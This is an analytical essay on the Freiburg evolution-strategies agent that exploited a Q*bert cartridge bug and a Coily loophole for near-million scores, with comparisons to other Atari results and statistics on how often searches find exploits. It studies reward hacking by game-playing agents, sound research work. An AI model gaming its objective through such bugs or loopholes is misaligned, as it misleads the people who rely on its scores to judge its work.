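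Later accounts mostly left out the failures. The conference version of the paper describes the bug without mentioning the 22 episodes in which the agent failed to trigger it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes that Chrabaszcz and Hutter helped write, describes the exploit as raising the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that the program had beaten the game, and also did not mention the failures. The figure of nearly a million is accurate for a successful episode, but it depends on the 25,000-step cap. Lehman and colleagues note that the agent kept scoring until the cap ended the game and could apparently have continued indefinitely.

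### Why so many standard deviations are zero

The standard deviation is zero in nine of the twelve entries in the Q*bert table, so in each of these the policy earned the same score in all 30 episodes. That would be normal in Pong, where a policy that wins every point always scores 21. But a Q*bert score of 12,775 is the sum of many separate gains, and a policy that played 30 different games would be very unlikely to reach the same total in all of them. The idle steps at the start probably made no lasting difference, so the policy played essentially the same game each time. Machado and colleagues had already warned that the effect of idle starts varies between games and that they have no effect in Freeway.

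For these nine policies, then, 30 episodes provide little more information than one. The test may never have put the policy in an unfamiliar situation, so a result of 12,775 ± 0 does not show that it plays dependably.

The starting delay did matter for the other three policies, which were the canonical ones at the five-hour mark. Small timing errors matter in Q*bert because, as Machado and colleagues point out, a single wrong action can send the player off the pyramid. Losing a life then changes everything that follows. The delay changed the middle run's score by only 25 points and the lowest run's by thousands. The policy that had found the bug scored either a few thousand points or almost a million, depending on the delay.

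Play is deterministic after the idle steps, so a delay that leads to the bug once will lead to it every time. The "8 in 30" figure therefore estimates the share of starting delays from which this policy reaches the bug. It also rests on fewer than 30 different games. If all 31 possible delays are equally likely, 30 random draws will include only about 19 different ones on average. The group varied only the start, so it is unknown how often the policy would have reached the bug with randomness during play.

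A policy this unreliable could still do well in training. Each variant played one game, starting after a randomly chosen delay. If that delay led to the bug, the variant went to the top of the ranking, even if it would have failed after most other delays.

The same fragility appeared in games where the policies were not exploiting a bug. The best canonical policy in Breakout learned to open a hole at one side of the wall and send the ball through it, a strategy also seen in reinforcement learning agents. It averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, because it lost almost at once from some starting positions. In Pong, all three OpenAI ES runs finished with perfect scores, while the canonical runs averaged 21, 11.2 and −9.8. A negative score means the computer opponent won more points than the policy.

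### Poor solutions in Seaquest and Enduro

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface regularly for air. Most of the evolved policies dived to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, until they ran out of oxygen. The three canonical ES runs scored 2,850, 1,203 and 947 points, and the OpenAI ES runs scored 1,424, 1,040 and 960. In Machado and colleagues' benchmark, DQN averaged 1,397 after 50 million frames, which is higher than the scores of two of the three canonical ES runs.

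Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe this behaviour as a local optimum that is easy to reach and hard to leave. Diving and shooting scores far more than random play, so a search finds it early. To do better, a policy would have to stop shooting, surface in time and then start shooting again. A variant that does only part of this probably scores lower, and the search discards it.

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues independently found the same problem in Seaquest. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they report that their evolution strategy soon stalled at a median of 960 points, with a policy that shot fish at the bottom and never came up for air. The lowest OpenAI ES run in Freiburg scored exactly 960 in all 30 episodes. Conti and colleagues got past this policy with a version that rewarded policies for behaving differently from earlier ones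 as well as for scoring points. A second version, which started with the score alone and added the novelty reward only gradually, got stuck in the same place. They also note that OpenAI's original experiment, with different settings, had avoided this solution.

In Enduro, a racing game, the evolved policies kept the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, occasionally running into the car in front and bouncing back. The canonical runs scored 87, 77 and 69, and the OpenAI ES runs scored 115, 80 and 58. The group again judged that the search had stopped at a simple behaviour that was much better than random play.

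Fuks and colleagues later gave canonical ES five new training runs per game, with the same 400 processors and ten hours. The results were similarly poor, ranging from 1,200 to 3,128 points in Seaquest and from 25 to 122 in Enduro. They added Bank Heist and Phoenix to the original eight games but dropped Q*bert, so these runs provide no further evidence on how often canonical ES finds the bug.

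## What counts as a bug: the two Q*bert exploits and harder cases

The Freiburg search produced two odd ways of playing Q*bert. In one, the policy kept jumping off the pyramid to kill the snake that was chasing it. In the other, it completed the first pyramid and then collected points without moving on to the next. The points could have come from a defect in the emulator, from rules that work as written but reward the wrong thing, or from a good strategy that nobody had thought of, so odd play alone does not show that a program is faulty.

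### Four explanations for a strange score

- A bug is a fault in the game's own program. The program does something its programmer did not intend, and it does so on a real console as well as in an emulator.
- An emulator flaw is a fault in the software that imitates the console. Given the same cartridge and the same joystick movements, a real console would behave differently.
- A scoring loophole needs no faulty code. The program works as its programmer intended, but the rules let a player gain or keep points without doing what the points are meant to reward. The Tennis player who never serves, and so never loses a point, is using a loophole.
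- An unexpected strategy earns points for something the designers did want to reward, but in a way that surprises whoever is watching.

A player can exploit a bug, an emulator flaw or a loophole. An unexpected strategy is not an exploit, however high it scores.

These definitions are hard to apply because they depend on what the designers intended, and games rarely come with a precise specification. *We'll Fix It in Post* (Truelove, Santana de Almeida and Ahmed, 2021), which classified 12,122 bug fixes from the update notes of 30 popular games, says that the main requirement of a game is usually just to be fun. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) points out that an error in play need not be a software bug in the narrow sense of a function that returns the wrong value.

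Evidence of the designers' intentions therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the manual, other versions of the game or the programmers themselves. Bump 'n Jump, a driving game for the Atari 2600, gives 50,000 bonus points to a player who finishes a course without wrecking a car. Federico and Trionfo (1998), in *The Complete 2600 Easter Egg Archive*, could not tell whether the programmers had meant to include this. Two months later, Federico (1998), in *Easter-Egg Update*, printed a reader's answer that the Atari version copies the bonus from the arcade original, so it was a rule of the game and not an error.

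Truelove and colleagues treat exploits as one type of bug, in which players gain an unfair benefit from behaviour the developers did not intend. Their other types describe what goes wrong in the game, such as an object outside the space meant for it or a variable with the wrong value. One fault can fit several types, and they labelled each fix by its main effect. It is more useful here to call the fault a "bug" and a player's use of it an "exploit", because a bug can exist for decades before anyone exploits it.

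Makers of tool-assisted speedruns, who prepare every joystick movement in advance on an emulator, also distinguish bugs in a game from bugs in the emulator. TASVideos, a website that publishes such runs, accepts glitches in the game itself but bans techniques that work only because of emulation bugs. For runs that aim at the highest score, it also bans infinite scoring loops that delay completion. Both Q*bert exploits are such loops, so they would break the site's rules, although it would allow the bugs behind them.

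### Luring Coily off the pyramid

In one of the two exploits, the policy gathers some points at the beginning and then stops trying to finish the pyramid. It waits until Coily, the snake, is right next to it, then jumps off the edge. Coily follows and falls, which earns 500 points. The policy repeats this until the game ends.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained this in two ways. In their February 2018 preprint, the policy loses a life with every jump, but killing the snake earns enough points to regain the life. In the conference version, published later that year, the game does not count the jump as a lost life, for a reason the group did not know. They added that this had turned out to be a known bug.

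If the preprint's explanation is right, the exploit is a scoring loophole, because each rule works as intended but together the rules reward dying. If the conference version's explanation is right, the exploit is a bug, because the program fails to take away a life when it should.

The game's rules support the conference version. According to the manual for Atari's 1987 reissue of the Parker Brothers cartridge, players earn extra lives only by completing pyramids, not by scoring points. A policy that never got past the first pyramid could not earn any, so its game would end after four jumps off the edge. The preprint's explanation would make more sense for the arcade machine, which does award extra lives at set scores. A player is also supposed to lose a life by jumping off the pyramid, so a jump without that penalty contradicts the rules.

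Players had also described the trick. The Atari Compendium, a website that catalogues bugs in the console's games, credits a player named Tom E. Swingle with finding that jumping off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, does not cost a life. This lets a player run the score counter past its limit without leaving the first pyramid. The Freiburg policy jumped off to the left instead, from a neighbouring cube. In an AtariAge forum thread about the Freiburg result, started by mckafka99 (2018), another player, FujiSkunk, wrote that Q*bert has to jump off the top cube just as Coily jumps onto it, and that this works every time.

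This exploit cannot have produced the score of nearly a million. At 500 points per snake, the policy would have needed almost 2,000 snakes within the 28-minute time limit, or more than one a second. Each new snake also takes time to hatch. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report how many points the trick earned or which training run learned it.

### The blinking pyramid

The very high scores came from the other exploit. When Q*bert changes the last cube of a pyramid, the game normally awards the completion bonus while a countdown runs, then shows the next pyramid. In the Freiburg policy's best games, the next pyramid never appeared. The cubes kept blinking, the score kept rising, and Q*bert hopped from cube to cube in a way that looked random to the group. A million points in 28 minutes is about 600 points a second, so about every five seconds the policy collected as many points as the game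 normally awards for a whole pyramid.

Players soon worked out how to trigger this by hand. In mckafka99's thread, gsampson35 explained that the player must follow the policy's route over the first pyramid, pause for a split second when the round ends, and then move. At first Q*bert can reach only the bottom two rows. According to the Atari Compendium, he can climb higher by jumping while the cube under him is blue. If the player doesn't pause, a red Coily appears, the empty round ends, and the next one begins as usual.

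The player can also escape the bug by jumping onto a flying disc, if one remains at the lower left, and riding it to the top of the pyramid. A black Coily and some garbled graphics appear there, the round resets, and normal play resumes. This would have stopped the points, so it offered no benefit to the Freiburg policy.

The agent wasted lives before it triggered the bug. One AtariAge user, describing the group's video, said that Q*bert jumped off the bottom row three times in quick succession and completed the pyramid on his last life. Another user wondered whether being on the last life helped trigger the bug. FujiSkunk doubted it, and the users did not settle the question.

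#### Reproduction on a real console

Many people first suspected the emulator. Commenters on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) argued that players had worn out the Atari cartridge without seeing anything like it, and one asserted that the bug existed only in the version the researchers had used. Users on AtariAge also suspected the emulator, and one tried to move after finishing a pyramid and could not. The suspicion was reasonable because, according to another user in mckafka99's thread, the Arcade Learning Environment was running an old version of the Stella emulator.

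The question was settled within a month. On 28 March 2018, gsampson35 announced that the glitch had been found, and a few days later he pointed other users to a video of him performing it on his own console. The conference version of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' paper cites a reproduction on the original hardware. If the behaviour occurs on a real Atari 2600, the fault must be in the cartridge's program, and the high score did come from a bug. Kotaku Australia reported that players had also duplicated it in tool-assisted runs, but these are weaker evidence because people make them on emulators.

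The emulator may still have affected how easily the policy reached the bug. According to the Compendium, repeating the policy's exact moves on a console or on Stella does not trigger the bug without the extra pause. But a person cannot copy joystick movements to within a sixtieth of a second, so the pause may only compensate for small timing differences.

#### Warren Davis's comment

Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and that he did not expect the arcade version to do the same. He also said he was not familiar with the Atari version's code. This distinction is missing from some coverage. Knight, for example, wrote in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* that even the game's creator was unsure what was happening, but Davis did not create the Atari version, which Dave Hampton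 wrote for Parker Brothers. Davis's comment is good evidence that nobody designed Q\*bert to behave like this, but it doesn't show what goes wrong inside the cartridge.

#### Whether anyone had seen it before

Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this bug "previously unknown", and the BBC reported that no human player was believed to have found the tricks. At least two players disagreed. One wrote in an AtariAge thread started by LS650 (2018) that he had seen this mode once on real hardware but did not know how he had triggered it. FujiSkunk had seen it often enough to be sure the fault was in the game, not the machine. It seemed to happen when he moved the joystick during the end-of-round bonus while Coily was still on the pyramid. He usually fell off the bottom, and the next pyramid then had the wrong starting colour. He did not think he had ever noticed the extra points.

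Both players wrote after the Freiburg video had appeared, so it may have influenced their memories. FujiSkunk's account is still fairly convincing, because he describes the wrong starting colour and says he gained nothing from the bug, and he could not have taken either detail from a video of a policy scoring nearly a million. The 2017 warning by Machado and colleagues about perfectly timed actions in Q*bert also shows that researchers already knew of some bug in the game, though it may not have been this one. The bug had probably surprised people playing at home since the 1980s. The exploit seems to have been new in 2018. It consists of a known sequence of moves that triggers the bug and the knowledge that staying on the blinking pyramid earns points.

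### A possible cause in the console's memory

In July 2020, a user called ChildOfCv returned to LS650's thread and explained that the endless bonus depends on two features of the program.

One is the way Coily moves. The program gives him a counter that runs down through 14 animation states. At state 7, the program compares his position with Q*bert's to choose his next cube, and changes his target row and column by one step. At state 0, it puts him on that cube. When the counter is above 14, he stands still until it has counted back down. The program sets the counter to 32 at the end of a round, and to a similarly high value when Q*bert catches the green ball, which freezes the enemies.

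If the freeze comes after state 7 but before state 0, the program has already set Coily's target but has not yet moved him. The countdown then passes state 7 a second time, and the program adds another step to the same target. When the countdown reaches state 0, Coily moves two cubes instead of one. Players sometimes see him do this after a green ball.

The other feature is the memory layout. The program stores a list of horizontal positions for drawing the enemies, one for each row of the pyramid except the top, where they never land when they first drop in. The countdown for the end-of-round bonus comes immediately after the list, at hexadecimal address D0. The console has so little working memory that there was hardly room for a gap between them.

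ChildOfCv's proposed sequence of events is as follows:

1. The round ends with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily in the row just above.
2. The program has already chosen to move Coily down one row when the end of the round freezes him.
3. The countdown passes state 7 again, and the program moves his target down by another row.
4. Coily lands in row seven. The Atari pyramid has only six rows, as Arcade History's *Q\*bert [Model PB5360]* notes, one fewer than the arcade game's.
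5. The program stores his horizontal position in the place where a seventh row's entry would be. That place is the bonus countdown.
6. It keeps doing so, and the countdown never reaches zero. The round cannot end, and the bonus keeps coming.

Coily is now below the visible pyramid, where the program cannot calculate his vertical position. It needs that position to compare him with Q*bert and choose a direction, so he stays where he is. His sound still plays because the program plays it when it chooses a move, not when it carries one out.

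This explains why, as players had observed, Coily has to be on the pyramid when the round ends and then vanishes. It may also explain the pause, although ChildOfCv did not argue this. If Q*bert jumps upwards at once, he may no longer be below Coily when the program chooses for the second time, and Coily stays on the pyramid. The red Coily that appears when players skip the pause would be consistent with that.

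ChildOfCv called the explanation just a theory and had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that displays the contents of memory. He asked for a saved game with the bug active, which could be used to test the idea by checking whether Coily's position keeps appearing at address D0. No one seems to have published such a test, so the cause of the bug remains unconfirmed. The evidence that it is a bug comes from the console and does not depend on this explanation.

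If the hypothesis is right, the bug fits at least three of the types that Truelove and colleagues use: an object outside the game space, a variable with the wrong value, and an unfair benefit to a player.

### Space Invaders, Alien and Breakout

Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that canonical ES finds solutions that "exploit the game design", but they mention bugs only for Q*bert. They also describe three other games in which the policies played in interesting ways, and that behavior is harder to classify.

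In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, and a mother-ship occasionally crosses the top of the screen. The best policy hit the mother-ship every time it appeared. The group explains that policies trained on unclipped scores give more weight to whatever brings a large reward, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. But the designers gave the mother-ship a high value so that players would try to hit it. Doing so is therefore an expected strategy, even if the policy neglects the other aliens.

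Alien is harder to classify. The policy picked up an item that makes the player invincible for a while, went to the place where new enemies appear, and killed them for points as they arrived. The item lets the player attack enemies, and the designers limited how long it lasts, so they evidently expected players to use it this way, though they may not have expected anyone to wait at the entrance. If the enemies' return was only meant to keep the player in danger, using it as a steady source of points is a loophole, but if it was meant to provide more targets, the policy was just playing well. Checking the manual or asking the programmer could settle which was intended, as checking the arcade version did for Bump 'n Jump.

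The time limit on invincibility makes the Alien strategy much less like the Q*bert exploits. The policy could not detect when its invincibility ended, so it could not stay at the entrance safely. The strategy offered no endless source of points, and there is no sign of faulty code, so "unexpected strategy" describes it better than "bug exploit".

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The best policy opened a hole at one side of the wall, which let the ball quickly hit many bricks from behind. This strategy might surprise an observer, but it doesn't exploit a bug, because every point still comes from breaking a brick, which is the aim of the game.

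A bad strategy is not an exploit either. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, collects cases of programs that satisfy their stated objective in unwanted ways. She includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", as Kotaku Australia quotes her. The Seaquest policies that dived to the bottom and ran out of air would not qualify, because they scored poorly under the game's own rules and the designers had left no loophole to exploit.

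### What it means for a search to find a bug

A black-box search cannot make these distinctions, because the score it receives does not show whether the points came from a bug, a loophole or skilful play. One Slashdot reader objected to the word "cheating", arguing that the program was winning according to the rules as it had discovered them. That description is fair, except that canonical ES does not discover rules. It keeps the parameter changes that come with higher scores.

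For the same reason, Butt and colleagues left studies of automated game-playing out of their review of methods for finding faults. They write that such programs can trigger bugs but are meant to reach a goal or a high score. Most bugs are also useless to a search of this kind. The Atari Compendium labels ten of its notes on Q*bert as bugs, and seven of them affect only graphics or sound. One leaves a piece of Q*bert at the bottom of the screen for a few seconds after he jumps. A policy could trigger these bugs thousands of times during training, and the search would not detect them.

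A bug that raises the score can be reported only after the search finds it and learns to exploit it. The Freiburg group explained how they thought this happened in a statement to The Register, which Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* quotes. The policy first had to learn, through many small improvements, almost to complete the first pyramid. They suspected that one variant then ran into the bug and scored much better than the others, so it got the largest weight in the average. This slowly moved the policy towards a region where more and more variants hit the same bug.

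That account fits how canonical ES works, but the group only suspected it and did not know exactly what triggers the bug.

Finally, a person had to watch the game. Otherwise, the same scores would have appeared in the table as an unusually good result with a very large standard deviation. A bug can also appear and disappear during training without leaving a trace. Some variants in the other Q*bert runs may have reached the blinking pyramid once or twice before being discarded with the rest of their round. The final scores cover only the policies that remained when training stopped, so readers can use them to identify which runs learned to use the bug, but not how many ever triggered it.

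## Whether more compute made the bug easier to find

The Freiburg result supports an argument about computing power only if a smaller budget would have found the bug less often. Chrabaszcz and colleagues varied only one part of the budget, the length of a training run. Every run used 400 processors and 798 variants per round, so their experiment does not test whether hundreds of processors were necessary. The processors mainly saved time, since one processor doing the same calculations in sequence would have reached the same policy in 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. The group also mention that smaller populations still gave good results in preliminary experiments, but they do not name the games.

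A larger budget could matter at three points:

- Discovery is the chance that at least one variant in a training run triggers the bug.
- Retention is the chance that selection then changes the policy itself, so that it triggers the bug too.
- Use is the chance that the finished policy triggers the bug in a given game.

The only reasonably good estimate is of how often a policy uses the bug. The record policy triggered it in 8 of 30 evaluation episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 46%. If all 31 starting delays are equally likely, that interval corresponds to 4 to 14 delays that lead to the bug.

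Whether a search keeps an exploit after finding it depends partly on how many variants it tries per round. Once 50 of the 798 variants in a round trigger the bug, or about 6%, they fill all 50 parent places, and the next policy is an average of bug users only. With ten times as many variants and still 50 parents, only 0.6% would need to trigger it. More processors could help a search keep a rare exploit, but nobody has tested this on Q*bert.

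A search also retains an exploit only if the emulator keeps awarding points for it. Q*bert's score counter rolls over to zero after 99,999, as Lehman and colleagues point out, but the policy's total kept rising. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the counter rolls over at a million, and the Arcade Learning Environment counted this as a loss of a million points, according to *First return, then explore* (2020). A search that reached such a score would have learned to avoid the rollover.

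### From one hour to five

None of the three canonical ES runs with 50 parents showed the bug after one hour, but one did after five. This is the most direct evidence that compute mattered. However, both measurements came from the same runs, and extra time can only add to a run's discoveries. The comparison shows that one policy started using the bug reliably enough to be noticed sometime after the first hour, but not how much a longer run improves the odds of finding the bug.

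The bug may also have turned up earlier and been lost. The group played two test games with each new policy during training, but a policy that triggers the bug in 8 of 30 games would trigger it in at least one of two games only 46% of the time. The group also smoothed its published curves, which could hide a brief appearance of the bug.

More training time generally produced better policies. Canonical ES improved significantly between the two marks in 16 of 24 cases. In five new runs per game by Fuks and colleagues, its average score rose in all nine games between two and ten hours of training, for example from 42 to 192 points in Bank Heist and from 1,962 to 4,063 in Alien.

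Better play could lead to the bug because a policy must complete the first pyramid before the cubes can start blinking. Weak players cannot trigger some bugs. *First return, then explore* reports that no earlier program had scored nearly enough in Montezuma's Revenge to make the counter roll over.

In Q*bert, though, the policies probably had the necessary skill within the first hour. The Atari pyramid has 21 cubes, and changing them all and collecting the bonus earns 3,625 points. All three canonical policies scored at least 5,850 after one hour, which is hard to explain unless they had completed a pyramid or were already luring Coily over the edge. After five hours, the three OpenAI ES policies had also passed 3,625 points. If all these policies could finish the first pyramid, the successful run needed its extra hours to find a route that ended with Q*bert and Coily in the right places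 at the right moment.

There is also evidence that extra training time often achieves nothing. In the Freiburg experiment, both algorithms went long periods without improving. In Fuks and colleagues' experiment, one of the five Pong runs scored 0 in every test game after two hours, and one still did after ten. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) reports that an evolution strategy with a large population stalled at about 1.5 points in Breakout, while DQN reached about 30. When the input was the console's memory instead of the screen, the evolution strategy learned faster at first but stopped improving at about 4 points.

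OpenAI ES is the other evidence against the premise. Each of its three Freiburg runs had 4,000 processor-hours, the same as the canonical runs, and none ended with a score near a million. So a large budget was not sufficient, though it may have been necessary.

### What six training runs can establish

The two algorithms' results are one success in three runs and none in three. An exact 95% confidence interval contains every success rate that would not make the observed result, or a more extreme one in the same direction, less than 2.5% likely. For no successes in three runs, the upper limit is the rate $p$ at which

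$$(1-p)^3 = 0.025,$$

which is 71%. The lower limit is zero. For one success in three, the interval runs from 0.8% to 91%.

| Algorithm, five-hour mark | Runs using the bug | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES, 50 parents | 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 91% |
| OpenAI ES | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |

These intervals overlap almost completely. If both algorithms find the bug equally often and exactly one of the six runs succeeds, that run is equally likely to belong to either algorithm, so it is no reason to prefer canonical ES. The data are compatible with canonical ES finding the bug in nearly every run or in only one run in a hundred.

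As with the average scores, three runs per algorithm were too few to answer the question. Even if one algorithm succeeded in all three runs and the other in none, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, would give a p-value of 0.1. With 15 runs each, five successes against none would give about 0.04. Those 30 runs would take 120,000 processor-hours, less than a fifth of what the group used for the whole experiment. Testing the time premise would take even less computing time, because half of the runs could stop after the first hour.

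### Longer runs or more runs

A simple model shows what a larger budget would do under ideal conditions. If a training run consists of $n$ independent tries, and each has the same chance $p$ of triggering the bug, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The Freiburg runs lasted at most a few thousand rounds. A run of 2,000 rounds tests about 1.6 million variants, about 320,000 of them in the first fifth of its running time.

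| Chance per variant | Discovery after 320,000 variants | Discovery after 1.6 million variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 3% | 15% |
| 1 in 1 million | 27% | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |

Five times the budget makes discovery almost five times as likely if the bug is very rare, but makes little difference if the bug is common. The Freiburg result is consistent with this model but doesn't confirm it. If we ignore retention and assume a true success rate of one in three after five hours, the model gives a rate of about 8% after one hour. Three runs would then all miss the bug at one hour 78% of the time, compared with 30% if the rate were already one in three. The three observed misses are therefore less than three times as likely under the model as under a constant rate.

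The model's main weakness is that it assumes tries are independent and equally likely to find the bug. The noise in each variant is random, but all 798 variants in a round are small changes to the same policy. If that policy falls off the edge before finishing the pyramid, most of the variants probably do too, and none of those can reach the bug. If it finishes with Coily nearby, many of the variants may come close to triggering the bug. The next policy is an average of the best variants, so it keeps most of this behaviour. A run that has settled into a way of playing that doesn't lead to the bug may test another million variants with little chance of finding it.

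Suppose that only a third of training runs reach a way of playing from which the bug is accessible. A single run then has at most a one-in-three chance of finding the bug, however long it lasts. New runs are independent because each begins with a different random network, so the chance that at least one finds the bug can reach 70% with three runs and 98% with ten. Under this assumption, several shorter runs would use the same processor-hours better than one very long run, provided that each lasts long enough for the network to learn the first pyramid.

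To reduce the large differences between runs with identical settings, Chrabaszcz and colleagues proposed a similar approach, managing a group of solutions together and giving more resources to the promising ones. This might improve ordinary scores, but it could make the bug harder to find, because a run may look mediocre until one of its variants triggers the bug.

### Looking for a second case

The Freiburg group trained 18 policies on Q*bert with canonical evolution strategies, three for each number of parents they tried. The 15 outside the main comparison appear only as points in a chart, and the text mentions only one run that learned to use the blinking pyramid. If no other run did, the success rate is 1 in 18, with a confidence interval of 0.1% to 27%.

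This larger total may be fairer, because the group chose 50 parents after seeing how the different numbers performed. They give no sign that Q*bert was the reason, but a run that averages 263,242 points makes its setting look good, so the choice may not be independent of the bug's discovery.

The 2019 Freiburg experiment left out Q*bert, for no stated reason, but it provides evidence about compute budgets. Fuks and colleagues tested progressive episode lengths, a method that starts training on very short games and doubles the time limit at each stage. The first limit was half the average length of a game played with random moves. Short games take less time to play, so the search usually completed more rounds with the same processors. The better of two schedules improved scores over ordinary canonical ES by an average of 80% after two hours and 32% after ten.

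In Space Invaders, however, the new method did worse. After two hours of training, the policies had never played long enough to see the mother-ship arrive, so they had not learned to shoot it for its large reward. The method tested more variants but gave each less chance to find rewards that come late in a game. A search for the Q*bert bug could have the same problem, since the endless bonus begins only after a policy has completed a pyramid. Compute is divided between the number of variants and the length of their games, and increasing one by reducing the other can make a particular discovery less likely.

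The genetic algorithm provides another comparison between budgets. When Such and colleagues raised its budget from one billion to six billion frames per run, all 13 scores rose, but by very different amounts:

| Game | 1 billion frames | 6 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 3,790 | 11,254 |
| Asteroids | 1,661 | 2,700 |
| Frostbite | 4,536 | 6,220 |
| Zaxxon | 6,180 | 7,864 |
| Seaquest | 798 | 850 |

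Scores in most games were still rising at six billion frames. Such and colleagues do not report any policy exploiting a bug, but they did not set out to look for one and did not test Q*bert. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that more search produces higher scores, but not that it produces more exploits.

Their results also show that some discoveries need little search. The median run of the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score on Frostbite in the third generation (about 3,000 candidates) and on Asteroids in the fifth (about 5,000). The amount of search needed depends on how common the right behaviour is among the networks tried, and nobody has measured this for the Q*bert bug.

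A later experiment, reported in *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* (Wong, de Nobel and colleagues, 2024), did include Q*bert. It trained policies with three evolution strategies, with five runs each. The average best scores were 7,355, 5,732 and 7,385 points, and the best single episode reached 14,700. None of the 15 runs therefore recorded a score like Freiburg's, which puts the upper limit for their success rate at 22%.

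These policies read the console's memory directly and had a single layer of weights connecting it to the actions, whereas the Freiburg network was much larger and worked from the screen, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. The right route may be easier or harder for such a policy to learn. Even if the experiments were comparable, one success in three runs against none in 15 would give a p-value of about 0.17.

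| Evolution strategy experiments on Q*bert | Training runs | Runs reported to use the blinking pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues, 2017 | 1 | 0 |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues, canonical ES with 50 parents | 3 | 1 |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues, canonical ES with other numbers of parents | 15 | none mentioned |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues, OpenAI ES | 3 | 0 |
| Wong and colleagues | 15 | 0 |

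These 37 runs used different algorithms, networks and budgets, so 1 in 37 does not estimate any one method's success rate. But the table contains only one known success, and no later experiment repeated the conditions that produced it.

### The missing denominator

Estimating how often a search finds bugs requires both the number of runs that found one and the number that did not. Publications tend to provide only the first number, and even that is incomplete. Researchers have little reason to write about a run in which the agent plays Q*bert normally and scores 6,000 points, so most readers never hear of it.

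Press coverage was also selective. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating* mentions that the Freiburg group tested eight games, but its examples are the two Q*bert exploits. The group was more open about its own selection. On *Canonical ES Atari*, the page for the experiment's code, Chrabaszcz labels the video of all eight games "Cherry picked solutions" and also links to a video in which the Q*bert policy fails to trigger the bug.

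The collection by Lehman and colleagues, which includes the Q*bert story, illustrates the problem on a larger scale. Its organizers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers who work on evolution in computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, from more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors told their own stories and the organizers describe the result as fact-checked, so it is good evidence that these things happened.

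The collection cannot show how often surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises, so it leaves out experiments without any, and they asked only people who use evolutionary methods, so it offers no comparison with reinforcement learning. They nevertheless write that the variety of the stories highlights "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice". Ninety submissions make it unlikely that surprises are extremely rare, but they could come from a small or a large share of all experiments. Lehman and colleagues recognize that the frequency is still unknown and suggest surveying researchers in future work.

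They also explain why the published record leaves out many surprises. Researchers often treat an exploited bug as an obstacle, fix it and start again. Their paper then describes the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. Exploits that spoil an experiment may therefore go unreported as often as uneventful runs do, so it is unclear whether exploits are more or less common than the literature suggests.

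*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports one such obstacle, a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers found it while using a tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game. A player who carries a key and jumps from a rope onto a certain platform loses the key and receives a reward. The key reappears in the first room after a while, so the player can repeat this forever. The search kept getting trapped in this loop, so the researchers added a rule that abandons any line of play as soon as it collects the reward. They might not have reported the bug if it had interfered less with the search.

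Several older stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection suggest that finding an exploit doesn't require much compute. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. He expected the problem to take many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The controllers applied forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed, and it sometimes recorded the force as zero. In the same year, a program evolved for a student tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe won many games by playing extremely distant moves. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include these moves, ran out of memory and crashed.

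Both searches ran on 1990s computers. Their bugs were easier to reach than the one in Q*bert because a single extreme number was enough, while the Q*bert policy had to complete a pyramid with the right timing. If more computing power helps find bugs, it should help most with those that require a long, precise sequence of actions. The Q*bert bug requires such a sequence, so it is plausible that more compute made it easier to find, despite the lack of data.

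Some of the missing data may be available without new training. For *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) trained OpenAI ES, the genetic algorithm and three reinforcement learning methods on 55 Atari games, with at least three runs of each method per game. They released the final policies and versions saved after one, two, four, six and ten hours, regardless of whether a run had produced anything unusual. Anyone could run the Q*bert policies from all 31 starting delays and count how many use the bug at each stage. With about three runs per method, the intervals would still be wide, but the count would include runs that never found the bug.

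## What reinforcement learning agents scored and exploited in the same years

Whether reinforcement learning had missed the bug that simple search exploited depends on which reinforcement learning agents are considered. In early 2017, their published scores on Q\*bert looked ordinary. By February 2018, when the Freiburg group posted its preprint, one agent had averaged more than twice as many points as the policy that triggered the blinking pyramid.

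### The baselines in the OpenAI comparison

Salimans and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with three reinforcement learning agents on Q\*bert.

| Method | Average score | Where test games began |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,590 | positions from human play |
| A3C, trained for one day | 13,752 | positions from human play |
| A2C | 15,759 | up to 30 idle steps |
| OpenAI ES | 147.5 | up to 30 idle steps |

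A2C is OpenAI's version of A3C, in which the parallel copies of the agent update the shared network together instead of one at a time. It is the fairest of the three baselines because OpenAI tested it under the same rules as the evolution strategy. A2C scored over a hundred times as much as the evolution strategy after about a third as many frames. HyperNEAT, an older evolutionary method, had scored 695.

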